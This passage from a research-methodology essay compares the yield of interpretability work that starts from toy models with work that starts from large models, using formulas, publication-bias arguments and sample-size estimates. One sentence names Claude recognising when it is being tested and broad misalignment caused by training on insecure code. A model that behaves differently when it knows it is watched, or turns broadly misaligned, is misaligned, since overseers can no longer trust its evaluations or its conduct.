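| Moderate | 50% | 40% | 20% | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Favourable to large models | 70% | 50% | 35% | 80% | 10% | 8% |
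| Favourable to toys | 30% | 30% | 9% | 90% | 40% | 36% |

With the moderate values, toys do better as soon as more than 25 per cent of their effects exist in large models.

The formula for toys also assumes that easily explained effects are as likely as others to exist in large models. Suppose researchers explain 80 out of 100 toy effects, and 20 of the 100 exist in large models. The formula gives 16 effects that are both explained and present in large models, but the actual number could be anything from 0 to 20. If neat effects, such as the regular shapes in toy models of superposition, are both easier to explain and rarer in large models, the true yield is below 16.

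An effect can also appear in both toy and large models for different reasons. If this is true of half the toy effects that carry over, the yield from toys drops from 16 to 8 per cent. Effects first found in a large model also need this correction, but it should be smaller if researchers chose the small model to match several measured properties.

Toy projects have the advantage of taking less work. If a project that starts from a large model takes four times as much work as a toy project, the same effort covers 25 large-model projects or 100 toy projects. Under the moderate values, the large-model projects then yield 5 explained effects, while the toy projects yield 80, of which 16 also occur in large models. But finding those 16 requires searching large models for all 80, which may take more work than the toy projects did.

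### Famous cases are a biased sample

The best-known examples are mostly successes, because researchers seldom publish a failed attempt to reproduce an effect. Liu describes one such attempt. A student built a simple dataset to study a large network's strange behaviour on real data, but the small version behaved differently. Making the simple data more complicated didn't help. They eventually noticed that the real data had an adjustable setting that could make it simpler, so they could start with the real case and simplify it. If projects that stop at the failed attempt go unreported, the share of effects that researchers can reproduce looks higher than it is.

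Effects found in small networks have the same problem. Grokking became famous because it was striking, and many less striking effects may have attracted no attention, whether or not they occur in large models. Of six well-known cases (grokking, double descent, lottery tickets, in-context gradient descent, the edge of stability and μP), the last two have the clearest support in ordinary language-model training. Counting only those two would make $x$ about one third, but adding or dropping a few cases would change the figure substantially.

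Many discoveries also can't be credited to just one direction. Induction heads were found in two-layer models, but GPT-3 had already made in-context learning, which they help explain, famous. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, their discovery later led to better state-space models, an alternative to transformers. That benefit could count for both directions. Work on μP moved from a theory of infinite networks to a 40-million-parameter model, then to one with 6.7 billion parameters, and back to smaller models for the ablations.

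Some effects have no usable small version yet. Claude's recognition that it is being tested may be one, and the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code does not appear reliably in small models. The formula gives such effects a yield of zero, so it understates what researchers can gain by starting with a large model, where they can sometimes explain or correct the effect directly.

A fair comparison would need a list of effects made when researchers first noticed them, before anyone knew how the work would turn out. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend cataloguing effects, registering studies in advance and publishing negative results, which would make such a list possible. Their own figures measure how much attention three effects received. The original papers on these effects had 7,272 citations by June 2025, and 389 papers at three major conferences in 2024 mentioned at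 least one of them.

The list would have to be long if the yields are similar. Distinguishing 20 per cent from 16 per cent would take about 1,400 effects of each kind, given the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. About 30 of each would be enough to distinguish 40 per cent from 10 per cent.
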